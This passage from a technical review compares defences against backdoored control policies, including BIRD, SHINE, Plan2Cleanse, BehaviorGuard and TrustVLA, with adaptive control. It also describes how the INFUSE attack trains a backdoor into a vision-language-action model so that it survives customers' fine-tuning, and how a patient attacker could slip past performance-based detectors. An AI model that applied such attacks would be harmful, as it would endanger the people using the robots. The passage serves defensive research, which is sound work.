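The attacker's false rewards train the value network to predict a high return when the trigger is present. BIRD therefore searches for a small, compact change $\Delta$ to the observation that leads the policy to actions to which the value network assigns high values. It then adds $\Delta$ to the observations in a clean environment and measures the real reward. If the reward falls by at least 90% of the largest possible difference in that environment, BIRD classifies the policy as backdoored.

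The recovered trigger rarely matches the attacker's exactly, so training the policy to ignore it may leave the real one working. In a team combat game, this training raised the win rate under the real trigger only from 1.3% to 6.7%. BIRD therefore first resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger, since the real trigger activates many of the same ones. With this step, the win rate reached 90.7%. The retraining solves

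$$\max_{\phi}\ \eta(\pi_\phi,\Delta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(s)\,\Vert\,\pi'(s)\big)\le\epsilon_1$$

where $\eta(\pi_\phi,\Delta)$ is the new policy's real return with the recovered trigger present. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's action probabilities depart from those of the original policy $\pi'$ in clean states. Limiting it protects the skills the policy already has.

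PolicyCleanse deals with triggers in an opponent's behaviour. It trains a second policy to play the opponent and rewards it for every point the robot loses. When this policy finds moves that make the robot fail, the defender replaces the robot's actions in those games with ones that earn a higher return. The robot then learns to imitate a mixture of corrected and normal games. SHINE reconstructs the trigger from the steps that best explain lost rewards and retrains the policy with that trigger present.

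A repaired policy has a clear advantage when the trigger is always present. Chen and colleagues tested BIRD in Breakout with the trigger on every frame, where an override would have had to control the paddle for the whole game. The repaired agents averaged 269 points, compared with 8 before the repair and 298 for the original agents without a trigger.

### Plan2Cleanse against retraining

In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues compared their method with PolicyCleanse at both finding triggers and countering them:

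| Measure | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a trigger, humanoid | 99.7% | 60.9% |
| Runs that found a trigger, four-legged robot | 94.6% | 59.5% |
| Runs that found a trigger, O-RAN, highly responsive | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Runs that found a trigger, O-RAN, moderately responsive | 90.6% | 48.4% |
| Runs that found a trigger, O-RAN, minimally responsive | 73.5% | 12.1% |
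| Win rate under attack, humanoid | 53.3% | 39.7% |
| Win rate under attack, four-legged robot | 31.3% | 40.3% |

Plan2Cleanse found triggers for the four-legged robot far more often than PolicyCleanse did, but the robot won fewer games with Plan2Cleanse. This suggests that the weak part of Plan2Cleanse is how it overrides the policy's actions. Its planner tries small variations on the failing policy's action and looks only a few steps ahead, while retraining can replace the failing behaviour altogether.

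The humanoid result may understate what fine-tuning can do. Chen and colleagues limited PolicyCleanse's repair to 50,000 state-action pairs, or only 500 games if a game lasts 100 steps, so that the two methods would use similar amounts of simulation. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues used 100,000 normal games for humanoids and 10,000 for four-legged robots. With that much data, PolicyCleanse might have narrowed the gap on humanoids.

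The Atari results put Plan2Cleanse roughly level with BIRD under attack:

| Game | Undefended | Plan2Cleanse | BIRD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, trigger | 0.033 | 0.950 | 0.960 | −0.037 |
| Breakout, trigger | 16.25 | 20.50 | 19.90 | 6.45 |
| Pong, no trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.867 |
| Breakout, no trigger | 22.93 | 22.93 | 19.90 | 8.22 |

Neural Cleanse lowered the agent's clean Breakout score by almost two-thirds, and under attack the agent scored fewer points than it did with no defence. If a defence recovers the wrong trigger, fine-tuning can damage the policy without removing the backdoor.

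BIRD's scores with and without the trigger are identical to the last digit, and so is the reported variation between runs. This could happen if both tests used the same random numbers and the repaired agents ignored the trigger completely. It could also be a copying error, so the BIRD figures warrant some caution.

SHINE is missing from the comparison because Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance, even though they used its official code and exchanged several emails with its first author about the settings.

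### BehaviorGuard against BIRD and SHINE

Yu and colleagues report scores for SHINE and for plain retraining, which continues the policy's training without first looking for a trigger. The last four columns give results with the trigger present. QMIX and COMA are two training algorithms for the team combat game.

| Game | Undefended, no trigger | Plain retraining | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
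| Breakout | 445.3 | 309.0 | 404.0 | 570.9 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 752.0 | 653.2 | 951.5 | 783.2 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 3.0 | – | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 27.7% | 43.6% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
| Sumo (humanoid) | 33.0% | 27.8% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 37.4% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% |
| Team combat, QMIX | 99.1% | 82.6% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
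| Team combat, COMA | 95.1% | 82.3% | 93.6% | 88.1% | 94.2% |

SHINE clearly beats BehaviorGuard in Breakout and Space Invaders. Averaged over all the games with scores, SHINE recovered 107% of the performance lost to the trigger and BehaviorGuard recovered 105%. A value above 100% means the defended policy outscored the original. SHINE's lead comes entirely from those two games. In the other six games in the table, SHINE averages 98% and BehaviorGuard 104%.

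Yu and colleagues probably did not run new tests for the BIRD column, and may instead have rescaled the published results to fit their own undefended scores. In all eight games that the two papers share, the fraction of lost performance that BIRD recovers agrees to within 0.2 percentage points. In Breakout, for example, it is 90% in both papers, although the undefended agents averaged 298 points in one and 445.3 in the other. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree so closely in every game.

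Their scores for Bharti and colleagues' projection match the *BIRD* results in the same way, so the finding that projection halves a Breakout agent's clean score seems to come from only one experiment.

SHINE's scores may also come from its original paper. If so, its lead in Breakout depends on results that one team, the only one known to have tried, could not reproduce.

Yu and colleagues also tested attacks designed to make the trigger harder to recover. The table shows the share of lost performance that each defence recovered:

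| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards kept within the normal range | 64% | 72% | 109% |
| Patch that moves around the four corners of the screen | 74% | 88% | 98% |
| Sequence of actions in a team game | 82% | 84% | 95% |

BIRD and SHINE need to identify the trigger before they can remove it. Normal-looking rewards hide the signal these defences search for, and a trigger spread over several steps is harder to reconstruct. BehaviorGuard only needs to detect a lasting change in the action probabilities, so these tactics affect it less.

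### Clean performance after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change how the policy behaves even when no trigger is present. The *BIRD* experiments give the clearest evidence because they include plain fine-tuning in a clean environment as a control. The control raised clean performance in six of nine tasks and never lowered it by more than 3%. BIRD lowered it in seven, by as much as 13% in Space Invaders. The loss in performance therefore seems to come mainly from BIRD resetting neurons and training the policy on altered observations.

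The control also left the backdoor almost untouched, raising the Breakout score under attack only from 8.0 to 10.6. If the trigger never appears in training, little in that training pushes the agent to change its response to it. The plain retraining in Yu and colleagues' comparison worked much better in Breakout. With the trigger present, the retrained agent scored 309.0, against 33.1 for the undefended agent. That retraining may have included triggered frames, but Yu and colleagues do not describe the training data in enough detail to tell.

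Retraining can also greatly reduce clean performance. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, it lowered the clean score in Pong from 16.9 to 7.1 and the clean win rate in You Shall Not Pass, a walking-robot game, from 48.7% to 37.3%. The control in *BIRD*, however, slightly raised the win rate in You Shall Not Pass, from 52.8% to 53.5%. The effect probably depends heavily on the training settings.

Fine-tuning sometimes improves a policy. SHINE raised the clean Breakout score from 445.3 to 505.5, and BIRD raised it from 298 to 320 in its original tests. Plain fine-tuning reached 317 in those tests, so nearly all of BIRD's gain could come from extra training. SHINE's gain may have the same cause.

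Plan2Cleanse reports that the clean Breakout score fell from 22.93 to 19.90 with BIRD. It ran BIRD for about 50,000 steps, while Yu and colleagues describe the standard procedure as 1,000 episodes of up to 2,000 steps each. The reset neurons may not have been retrained for long enough to recover their normal function.

### One-off and continual fine-tuning

These changes differ from the parameter drift that Plan2Cleanse warns about, which builds up over repeated updates. BIRD, SHINE and PolicyCleanse all repair the policy's weights once, before deployment. Any loss of skill is present when the repair ends, so the defender can measure it before using the policy.

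The warning applies to an owner who keeps training a deployed policy, for example to adapt a robot to new tasks. A network trained on new data can lose skills it learned earlier, which researchers call forgetting. Continued training may also weaken a backdoor, since the network learned that too. Cui, Han and colleagues study this in language models that users fine-tune in several stages after release. They note that simple backdoors fade over these updates, and propose an attack called P-Trojan for this setting.

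A defence that fine-tunes a control policy should remove the backdoor and preserve performance on the task. Ordinary fine-tuning is not designed to do either, and an attacker can design the backdoor to be among the last behaviours that fine-tuning removes.

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Zhou, Wei and colleagues designed the INFUSE attack on this principle (*Inject Once Survive Later*, 2026). The attacker poisons a vision-language-action model before customers download and fine-tune it for their own robots. The attacker has no access to the customers' data and cannot change the model afterwards.

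INFUSE first fine-tunes a clean model on several sets of tasks and measures how much each part changes. This measure gives equal weight to the average change in the parameters, the same change weighted by how strongly each parameter affects the training error, and the change in the part's activations. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that produce movements or read the robot's joint positions. INFUSE then freezes the parts that change most and trains the backdoor into the others, using a mixture of normal demonstrations and ones with a trigger object, such as a blue mug.

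Zhou and colleagues measure attack success as

$$\left(1-\frac{S_{\text{trigger}}}{C_{\text{trigger}}}\right)\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{C_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $S$ is the attacked model's task success rate, $C$ is a normal model's, and the subscripts show whether the trigger is present. The second factor lowers the score of an attack that also damages the model in normal use. After clean fine-tuning on the LIBERO household tasks, INFUSE averaged 95.3%. BadVLA, placed in the model at the same early stage, averaged 31.7%. On a real robot arm, the averages were 79.8% for INFUSE and 36.6% for BadVLA.

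*BadVLA* describes its attack as robust to fine-tuning. The two findings may differ because BadVLA's design lets the attacker influence the later training, while these tests did not. BadVLA was still dangerous after clean fine-tuning, as the models completed only 54% to 68% of tasks with the trigger present.

Fu and colleagues confirmed in their own experiments that INFUSE's backdoor survives fine-tuning on clean data. On two LIBERO task sets, the fine-tuned models completed about 98% of tasks without the trigger and none of 500 with it.

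They also tested a defence that repairs weights directly. It compares each part of the model with a clean copy and resets the 20% of parts that differ most. The table gives residual attack success against INFUSE, where lower is better:

| Task set | Weight reset | TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| Object | 37.3% | 0.6% |
| Goal | 98.9% | 1.7% |
| LIBERO-10 | 83.2% | 6.3% |

Against BadVLA, the reset left 99.9% of the attack's effect on average, while TrustVLA left 7.0%. The reset also needs a clean copy of the model, which someone who downloaded a poisoned one may not have.

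Fine-Pruning, which removes suspicious units from the network, did even worse because it pruned so heavily that the policy lost its ability to do the tasks along with the backdoor. On the Spatial tasks, the pruned INFUSE model failed all 500 episodes even without a trigger. Fu and colleagues' other pruning runs were incomplete, but most also showed near-total failure on clean tasks.

This comparison omits the strongest fine-tuning methods. A defender could try to recover INFUSE's trigger and retrain the parts of the policy that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes. Fu and colleagues did not test BIRD or SHINE, which were developed for much smaller policies.

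Fine-tuning a policy's weights cannot remove a backdoor written as an if-statement, because the if-statement is outside the network. A test-time override acts on the policy's final output, so it can work wherever the attacker put the backdoor, as long as the gate activates the override in time.

### When a repair becomes cheaper than overrides

A one-off repair takes hours but adds no computation once the policy is running. An online defence is quicker to set up but has to monitor the policy for as long as it is in use. Yu and colleagues timed both kinds on the same Atari games and the same hardware:

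| Defence | Preparation | Running 1,000 episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.75 min | 13.75 min |
| BehaviorGuard | 18.81 min | 16.22 min | 35.03 min |
| BIRD | 79.8 min | 13.76 min | 93.6 min |
| SHINE | 405 min | 13.60 min | 418.6 min |

Yu and colleagues give totals of about 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.75 hours for SHINE, excluding the time to run the episodes. Including that time, the totals are about 1.6 and 7.0 hours.

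BIRD takes 61 minutes longer than BehaviorGuard to prepare and saves 2.46 minutes per 1,000 episodes. It therefore becomes the cheaper option after

$$1{,}000\times\frac{79.8-18.81}{16.22-13.76}\approx 24{,}800\ \text{episodes}$$

For SHINE, the same calculation gives about 147,000 episodes. These estimates are rough because they depend on small differences in running time, and even the undefended and SHINE-repaired policies differ by 0.15 minutes.

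On Yu and colleagues' computer, 24,800 episodes would take less than seven hours with BehaviorGuard running. A physical machine making ten decisions a second would need about eight weeks of continuous operation if every episode lasted 2,000 steps. But a company can repair a policy once and install it on many machines, and a fleet of 1,000 robots would break even after about 25 episodes each.

Plan2Cleanse does almost all of its run-time computation during overrides. For a walking robot, each override takes about 2,000 simulated steps, so 25 overrides use about 50,000, as many as PolicyCleanse's whole repair set contains. In Breakout, a single game with 110 triggered steps, at 600 simulated steps per override, would use 66,000 steps, compared with about 50,000 for BIRD's fine-tuning. If nobody ever triggers the backdoor, Plan2Cleanse may never use as many steps as fine-tuning.

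PolicyCleanse took longer in its original tests. Finding a trigger typically took 138 minutes for four-legged robots and 154 for humanoids, and the repair took almost two more hours. Guo and colleagues used an older graphics card, so these times are not directly comparable with those for BIRD and SHINE.

When a defence runs can matter more than how long it takes. A defender can fine-tune for seven hours while the robot is switched off, but an override has to finish before the robot's next action. BehaviorGuard's extra computation averages well under a millisecond per step if episodes are near their maximum length, so the delay may not matter if the control loop has that much time to spare.

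### Using overrides to guide a repair

A defender with access to the weights can override unsafe actions at first, then use the recorded interventions to repair the policy. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) did this for accidentally unsafe policies in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*. As in Simplex, a safety controller overrides the policy's unsafe actions. Theirs uses a model of the machine to look $T$ steps ahead.

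In the simplest version of the repair, the defender runs the policy together with the safety controller and records each state and the action the machine executed. The defender then fine-tunes the policy to imitate these records, and repeats both steps until the safety controller no longer intervenes or a set number of rounds is reached.

Imitating the safety controller too closely could make the policy needlessly cautious, so Zhou and colleagues also developed a version that looks for safe trajectories the original policy would have been likely to produce. The policy then learns to be safe while changing its behaviour as little as possible. BIRD limits the KL divergence for the same purpose.

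The repair also reduces computation at run time. At every step, the system simulates the policy for $T$ steps. The safety controller solves an optimization problem to check the policy's action only if this simulation is unsafe, and solves a second one if it needs a substitute action. A safer policy therefore leads to fewer of these optimizations and less switching between controllers.

Recorded interventions could solve one of BIRD's main problems, which is that it has to train on an approximation of the trigger. A record of a real attack contains the actual trigger. TrustVLA's records would be especially useful, because it could store each triggered image with the action the policy chose after the repair. Training on these pairs would teach the policy to act as if the trigger were absent. Plan2Cleanse suggests a similar use of its planner's results when the defender has access to the policy's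 weights, but leaves it to future work.

The records would need careful filtering. When attacks are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms, and training on the replacement actions from those false alarms could teach the policy worse actions in ordinary play. BehaviorGuard's clock-driven actions would be poor examples even on triggered steps. An attacker could also provoke overrides to influence what the policy learns.

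Zhou and colleagues' stopping rule would not work for a backdoor either. An unsafe policy that runs for a long time without intervention has probably become safer, but a backdoored policy could run just as long because nobody has shown it the trigger. The defender would have to replay the recorded triggers to test the repair, and keep the gate running in case the policy has another backdoor.

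## Comparison with adaptive controllers

An adaptive controller uses the error it measures to adjust its own parameters while the machine runs. Engineers use one when they do not know a machine's properties precisely or expect them to change. Because these adjustments accumulate, the parameters can drift over a long run.

### How measured error changes the gain

Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, explain adaptation with a plant (the control engineer's word for the machine) that has a single state:

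$$\dot y=\theta y+u+d$$

Here $y$ is the distance from a target of zero, $\dot y$ is its rate of change, $u$ is the controller's command, and $d$ is an outside disturbance. The designer does not know $\theta$. If $\theta=3$ and nothing controls the plant, $y$ grows about 20-fold every second.

A fixed controller $u=-Ky$ can hold the plant only if $K$ is greater than $\theta$. The adaptive controller instead raises its gain whenever there is an error. Without an optional cubic term, it is

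$$u=-(c+\hat\theta)\,y,\qquad \dot{\hat\theta}=\Gamma y^2$$

where $c$ is a fixed positive gain, $\hat\theta$ is the adjustable part and $\Gamma$ is the adaptation rate. Writing $k=c+\hat\theta-\theta$ for the excess gain turns the plant into $\dot y=-ky+d$, so the error shrinks once $k$ is positive. If there is no disturbance, the error dies out and the gain stops rising. It usually stops at a value other than $\theta$, which does no harm as long as the value is high enough.

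### Drift under a constant disturbance

Suppose a steady wind pushes on the plant. The error then settles near $d/k$ instead of zero, and any error raises the gain further. With $\Gamma=1$,

$$\dot k\approx\frac{d^2}{k^2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad k^3\approx k_0^3+3d^2t$$

where $k_0$ is the excess gain at the start. The excess gain therefore grows roughly as $(3d^2t)^{1/3}$ and never settles. With $d=1$, it is about 14 after 1,000 seconds and 144 after a million.

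*Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control* (Sanei and French, 2004) proves that the gain also grows forever for a wider class of one-state plants. The gain can never fall, so it must either grow forever or level off. It could level off only if the error were exactly zero, but then the controller would apply no force and the disturbance would move the plant again.

This drift is hard to notice because performance improves as it happens. In the example, the error falls from 0.07 after 1,000 seconds to 0.007 after a million. In a simulation of a system with three states in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), the controller's parameters likewise grow without bound under a persistent disturbance while its output stays well regulated.

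### When a high gain becomes unstable

A high gain is harmless in the one-state model, but in real machines it can destabilise fast dynamics that the model leaves out, such as motor lag. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) simulated a plant whose controller was designed for first-order behaviour, and added a fast, well-damped component that the design ignored. Under simple proportional control, the plant would be stable at any positive gain without this component, but the component makes it unstable at gains above about 17.

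With a constant target and a small sinusoidal disturbance, the output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but the feedback gain drifted over several hundred seconds until the system became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect, but it had to be much larger to act as quickly. None of the algorithms that Rohrs and colleagues analysed with a constant target could stop this drift at any disturbance frequency they tried.

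They found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. The one-state model gives the same rule, because the gain reaches a dangerous level $k^*$ after about $k^{*3}/(3d^2)$ seconds. Halving the disturbance quadruples the time to instability but does not prevent it.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use these algorithms only with "safety nets", such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, lists their counterexample among several failures that researchers need to explain and remedy before engineers can trust adaptive control. He describes it as an attempt to disqualify adaptive control algorithms altogether.

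### Four remedies for drift

Researchers have developed several ways to stop or limit drift:

| Remedy | How it works | What the designer needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Stops adapting while the error is small | An upper limit on the disturbance | A small error can remain even after the disturbance ends |
| Leakage | Steadily pulls the gain back towards zero | No limit on the unknown parameter | An error can remain even with no disturbance |
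| Projection | Stops the gain at a fixed maximum | An upper limit on the unknown parameter | A tiny disturbance can keep the error from reaching zero |
| Persistent excitation | Keeps the target moving so that the data reveal the true parameters | A target signal rich in low frequencies | The machine must keep moving, and may tolerate only small disturbances |

Leakage changes the update to $\dot{\hat\theta}=\Gamma y^2-\sigma\hat\theta$. When the error is small, the second term lowers the gain until the unstable plant starts to move away again. Karafyllis and Krstic give an example that also includes the cubic term, with $\theta=3$, $c=1$, $\Gamma=10$ and $\sigma=0.5$. According to their formula, the plant comes to rest 0.31 from its target, even with no disturbance. This error depends on the unknown $\theta$, so the designer cannot know it in advance.

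Sanei and French compare dead zones with projection using the sum of the largest error, the largest command and the fastest change in command. Projection does worse if the designer sets the limit on the unknown parameter far too high, because the gain can drift for a long time before reaching that limit. The dead zone does worse if the designer greatly overestimates the disturbance.

In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Åström sums up his advice as the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". He suggests monitoring whether the target signal varies enough to learn from. If it does not, the controller can add small test movements or stop adapting.

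Recent work combines several of these ideas. Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, use a controller with one adjustable number $z$, which sets its gain:

$$\dot z=\Gamma e^{-z}\max\big(V(y)-\varepsilon,\,0\big)$$

Here $V(y)$ measures the size of the error and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Adaptation stops inside the tolerance and slows as $z$ grows, and the controller pushes back disproportionately hard against large errors. The error provably falls to the chosen tolerance eventually and the gain stays bounded, even if the designer doesn't know how large the disturbance or the unknown parameters are. The proof requires the command to act in the same place as the disturbance, so that it could cancel the disturbance directly, and the designer must know which direction each command pushes. The method prevents endless drift, but $z$ never decreases, so a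 brief large disturbance can raise the gain permanently.

### A dead zone compared with an override

A dead zone resembles the gate in a backdoor defence. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) writes it as a switch $\alpha_t$, which is 1 when the adaptation error exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If $\Delta_t$ is the update the controller would make at step $t$, its parameters after $T$ steps are

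$$\hat\theta_T=\hat\theta_0+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\alpha_t\Delta_t$$

An adaptive controller accumulates every update made while its switch is open. A backdoor defence with gate $g_t$ replaces the action only at steps where the gate is open, and leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. If the switch and the gate each opened by mistake on 99 steps, the adaptive controller would carry 99 unwanted updates into the next run, while the overridden policy would start that run unchanged.

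Within a run, the difference is smaller because an override can also leave the machine in a position from which the policy recovers poorly. Restarting the machine removes that problem, but an adaptive controller keeps its gain unless its parameters are also reset.

### A five-second trigger

A backdoored policy can disturb an adaptive controller. Suppose the controller keeps the plant at its target while the policy adds small corrections, and a trigger then makes the policy push with a force of 10 for five seconds. With $\Gamma=1$, the excess gain rises from 1 to about $(1+3\times100\times5)^{1/3}\approx11.4$.

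When the trigger ends, the error dies out but the gain stays near 11.4. If the real machine becomes unstable at gains above 10, it remains unstable even after the trigger is gone and the policy is behaving normally. A test-time override could have blocked the push without a lasting change to the controller.

A more patient attacker could use a force of 0.1. The gain would reach 10 after about 33,000 seconds, or nine hours. Over that time the error would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, so a detector that checks for falling performance would miss the attack.

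Remedies for drift also limit this attack. A dead zone wider than 0.1 would block the weak push, though not the strong one. Leakage would keep the gain lower during the strong push and bring it down afterwards, within a few seconds at the rates in Karafyllis and Krstic's example. Projection would cap the gain, which protects the machine if the cap is below the level at which the machine becomes unstable.

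### Adding $\mathcal L_1$ adaptive control to a learned policy

Engineers can also leave the policy in charge and use adaptation only to compensate for an inaccurate model of the machine. In $\mathcal L_1$ adaptive control, a model predicts how the machine should respond to each command. The controller treats any difference between the predicted and the measured motion as a disturbance $\hat\sigma$ and subtracts a smoothed version of it from the policy's command:

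$$u=u_{\text{policy}}-C(\hat\sigma)$$

The filter $C$ removes fast variations, so the estimate can change quickly without causing rapid commands that would excite the machine's unmodelled dynamics. This suits a robot that picks up a heavy load or flies into a gust of wind, because its response again roughly matches the dynamics the policy was trained on.

An adaptive controller offers little protection against a backdoor. It corrects differences between the robot's predicted and actual motion, and the prediction already includes the policy's command. If a triggered policy orders the robot to lean forward and the robot does so, there is no difference to correct. If a gust pushes the robot back, the controller cancels the effect of the gust and helps the robot carry out the attacker's command.

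The trigger also does less lasting damage than in the five-second example, because common versions recalculate $\hat\sigma$ at each sample from the latest prediction error instead of adding up errors over the whole run. The correction therefore fades soon after the error does.

### Networks that adapt to their own predictions

Test-time adaptation retrains a deployed network on new, unlabelled data, for instance when camera images show weather that was missing from the training data. Some methods train the network to make more confident predictions, while others train it on its own current predictions as if they were correct labels.

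Neither kind has a measured error to correct. If a network wrongly gives "turn left" a probability of 0.6, training on its own answer might raise that to 0.7, and the next update starts from the larger error. Errors can accumulate this way even though each update is small.

A backdoor makes it riskier for a controller to adapt using its own predictions, because triggered predictions tend to be confident. The STRIP detector relies on this confidence. An adaptation method that rewards confidence would barely change these predictions. A method that trains on its own labels would train the network to keep taking the attacker's action, so repeated triggers could strengthen the backdoor.

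### Repairing a network from suspicious inputs

*Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2024) describes a method that updates the network for the opposite purpose, to remove a backdoor. It finds triggered images among those a deployed classifier receives, then removes the neurons responsible. It needs only 100 unlabelled images, about ten of which contain the trigger in the main tests. Although the method works at test time, it changes the model permanently.

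To test an image, the method temporarily removes the neurons that respond most strongly to it, along with others chosen by their importance to the batch. It then counts how many of the batch's 100 predictions change. If the image contains a trigger, removing these neurons tends to disable the backdoor, which changes the predictions for the other triggered images and some clean ones. The method treats the six images that cause the most changes as triggered.

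It then estimates two Shapley values for each neuron, one for the attack's success and one for ordinary accuracy. Each value is the average change in that measure when the neuron is removed, taken over many random orders of removal. The method permanently removes neurons that matter a lot to the attack and little to accuracy. The images have no labels, so it uses the original network's predictions as labels.

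The table gives averages over seven attacks on a classifier of small color photographs:

| Test | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 92.3% | 88.2% |
| Repaired, 10% of images triggered | 89.7% | 2.3% |
| Repaired, 1% triggered, 20 batches combined | 84.5% | 5.7% |
| Repaired using randomly chosen images | 83.7% | 65.2% |

The repair works well when triggers are common, but it lowers accuracy by almost eight percentage points when they are rare. Poor detection damages the network and leaves most of the backdoor in place, as the last row shows. An existing detector, TeCo, caused a similar failure on another type of network, where attack success still averaged 65.6%. A false alarm here can permanently remove useful neurons, whereas with an override it affects one action. The method also picks six suspects from every batch, so running it on entirely clean images could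 damage a healthy network.

Guan and colleagues argue that repairing the model is better than cleaning every input, because the defender doesn't have to keep running a slow check. Fine-tuning before deployment involves the same trade-off. They tested only image classifiers, and repairing a control policy would be harder. If pruning caused the same 2.6-point loss in a policy, it would make about one more wrong decision every 38 steps, and each could affect the steps that follow. A humanoid that falls within 54 steps would also fall before the defender had collected 100 observations, so the repair could only prevent later attacks.

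### Shields that learn about the machine

An adaptive shield updates its model of the machine without changing the policy. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a fixed point. The shield blocks any acceleration that would leave too little distance to brake. Because the train's exact response to commands is unknown at first, the shield assumes weak brakes. Measurements of the train's actual acceleration then let the shield allow some acceleration it would have blocked before.

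At 20 metres per second, a train that can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements show that the brakes can achieve at least 0.8, the stopping distance falls to 250 metres, and the shield can let the policy drive fast for another 150 metres.

The program replaces a bound only with a tighter one, and the designer has to prove that each kind of update is statistically sound. The safety guarantee is probabilistic because noisy measurements can make any estimate wrong. A second learned policy can decide which measurements to use. A backdoor in that policy could keep the shield too restrictive, but the proven limit on the risk of unsafe bounds would still hold.

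This shield learns how the train responds to a command, which does not depend on why the policy gave it, so a trigger in the driving policy cannot make the shield learn that a dangerous command is safe. But an attacker who falsified the acceleration measurements could do lasting damage, because the shield would keep a false bound after the attack ended.

The one-way update also assumes that the brakes don't change. If they wore down from 0.8 to 0.5, the shield would still start braking 250 metres from the stopping point, and the train would pass that point at about 12 metres per second. Feng and colleagues also give an example with an unknown slope, where the bound loosens as the train moves away from the place it measured. A similar allowance for wear would need a limit on how fast brakes can wear.

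### When the machine itself changes

Adaptive controllers have a clear advantage when the plant changes permanently. Suppose a fixed controller has a gain of 6 and $\theta$ rises from 3 to 8, perhaps because a robot now carries a heavy load. The error then grows more than sevenfold each second. An adaptive controller that started with the same gain would raise it until the error shrank again, as long as the machine could tolerate the higher gain.

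A backdoor override is not designed to compensate for a heavy load. Plan2Cleanse overrides the policy in response to an opponent's moves, so a heavy load would leave the original policy in control. If a trigger did activate the override, the planner would choose an action using a simulator that did not include the load. PolicyGuard would compare the loaded robot with recordings of an unloaded one and might flag nearly every step. Replacing the policy's actions at those steps would help only if the replacement could handle the load.

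A system could use both methods. While the gate is open, the controller could stop adapting, as Åström advises for bad data:

$$\dot{\hat\theta}=(1-g_t)\,\Gamma y^2$$

The override would handle the trigger, and the controller would not learn from it. A false alarm would pause adaptation for one step, and a missed trigger would let one triggered step affect the gain. The detector would have to look for signs of the trigger itself, because flagging any unfamiliar movement would also stop the controller from adapting to the heavy load.

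### Testing Plan2Cleanse against adaptive control

Chen and colleagues claim that Plan2Cleanse avoids the drift that adaptive schemes may cause, but they do not test an adaptive baseline. Their argument holds for controllers with no protection against drift, but it is weaker for a controller with leakage, whose gain can recover after a trigger, and for the 2025 design, whose gain has a proven limit.

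A direct test could use a simulated robot with continuous movements and a known backdoor, because the adaptive controllers described above need continuous commands. Researchers would run the same policy alone, with Plan2Cleanse, with an adaptive controller, and with both. The adaptive controller should include leakage or a dead zone, because controllers without either are known to drift.

Researchers would test each system with a short trigger, the same trigger repeated many times, a weak constant push and a permanent loss of motor strength. They would also run each system with no trigger or other change, to measure how much each defence reduces performance in normal operation. After every trigger, they would record the return, the controller's gains and the distance from a paired run without the trigger. These measurements would show whether the trigger had caused a lasting change in the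 controller or had only left the robot out of position.

The runs would have to be long, because in the nine-hour example a ten-minute test would raise the gain only from 1 to about 2.7, and the smaller error would make adaptation look successful. Researchers could shorten the test with a stronger push, but they should first check that the gain still follows the same path. The repeated triggers would test Chen and colleagues' claim most directly. If a controller with leakage returned to its earlier gains between triggers and kept its clean performance, Plan2Cleanse would have no advantage in long-term stability on that task.
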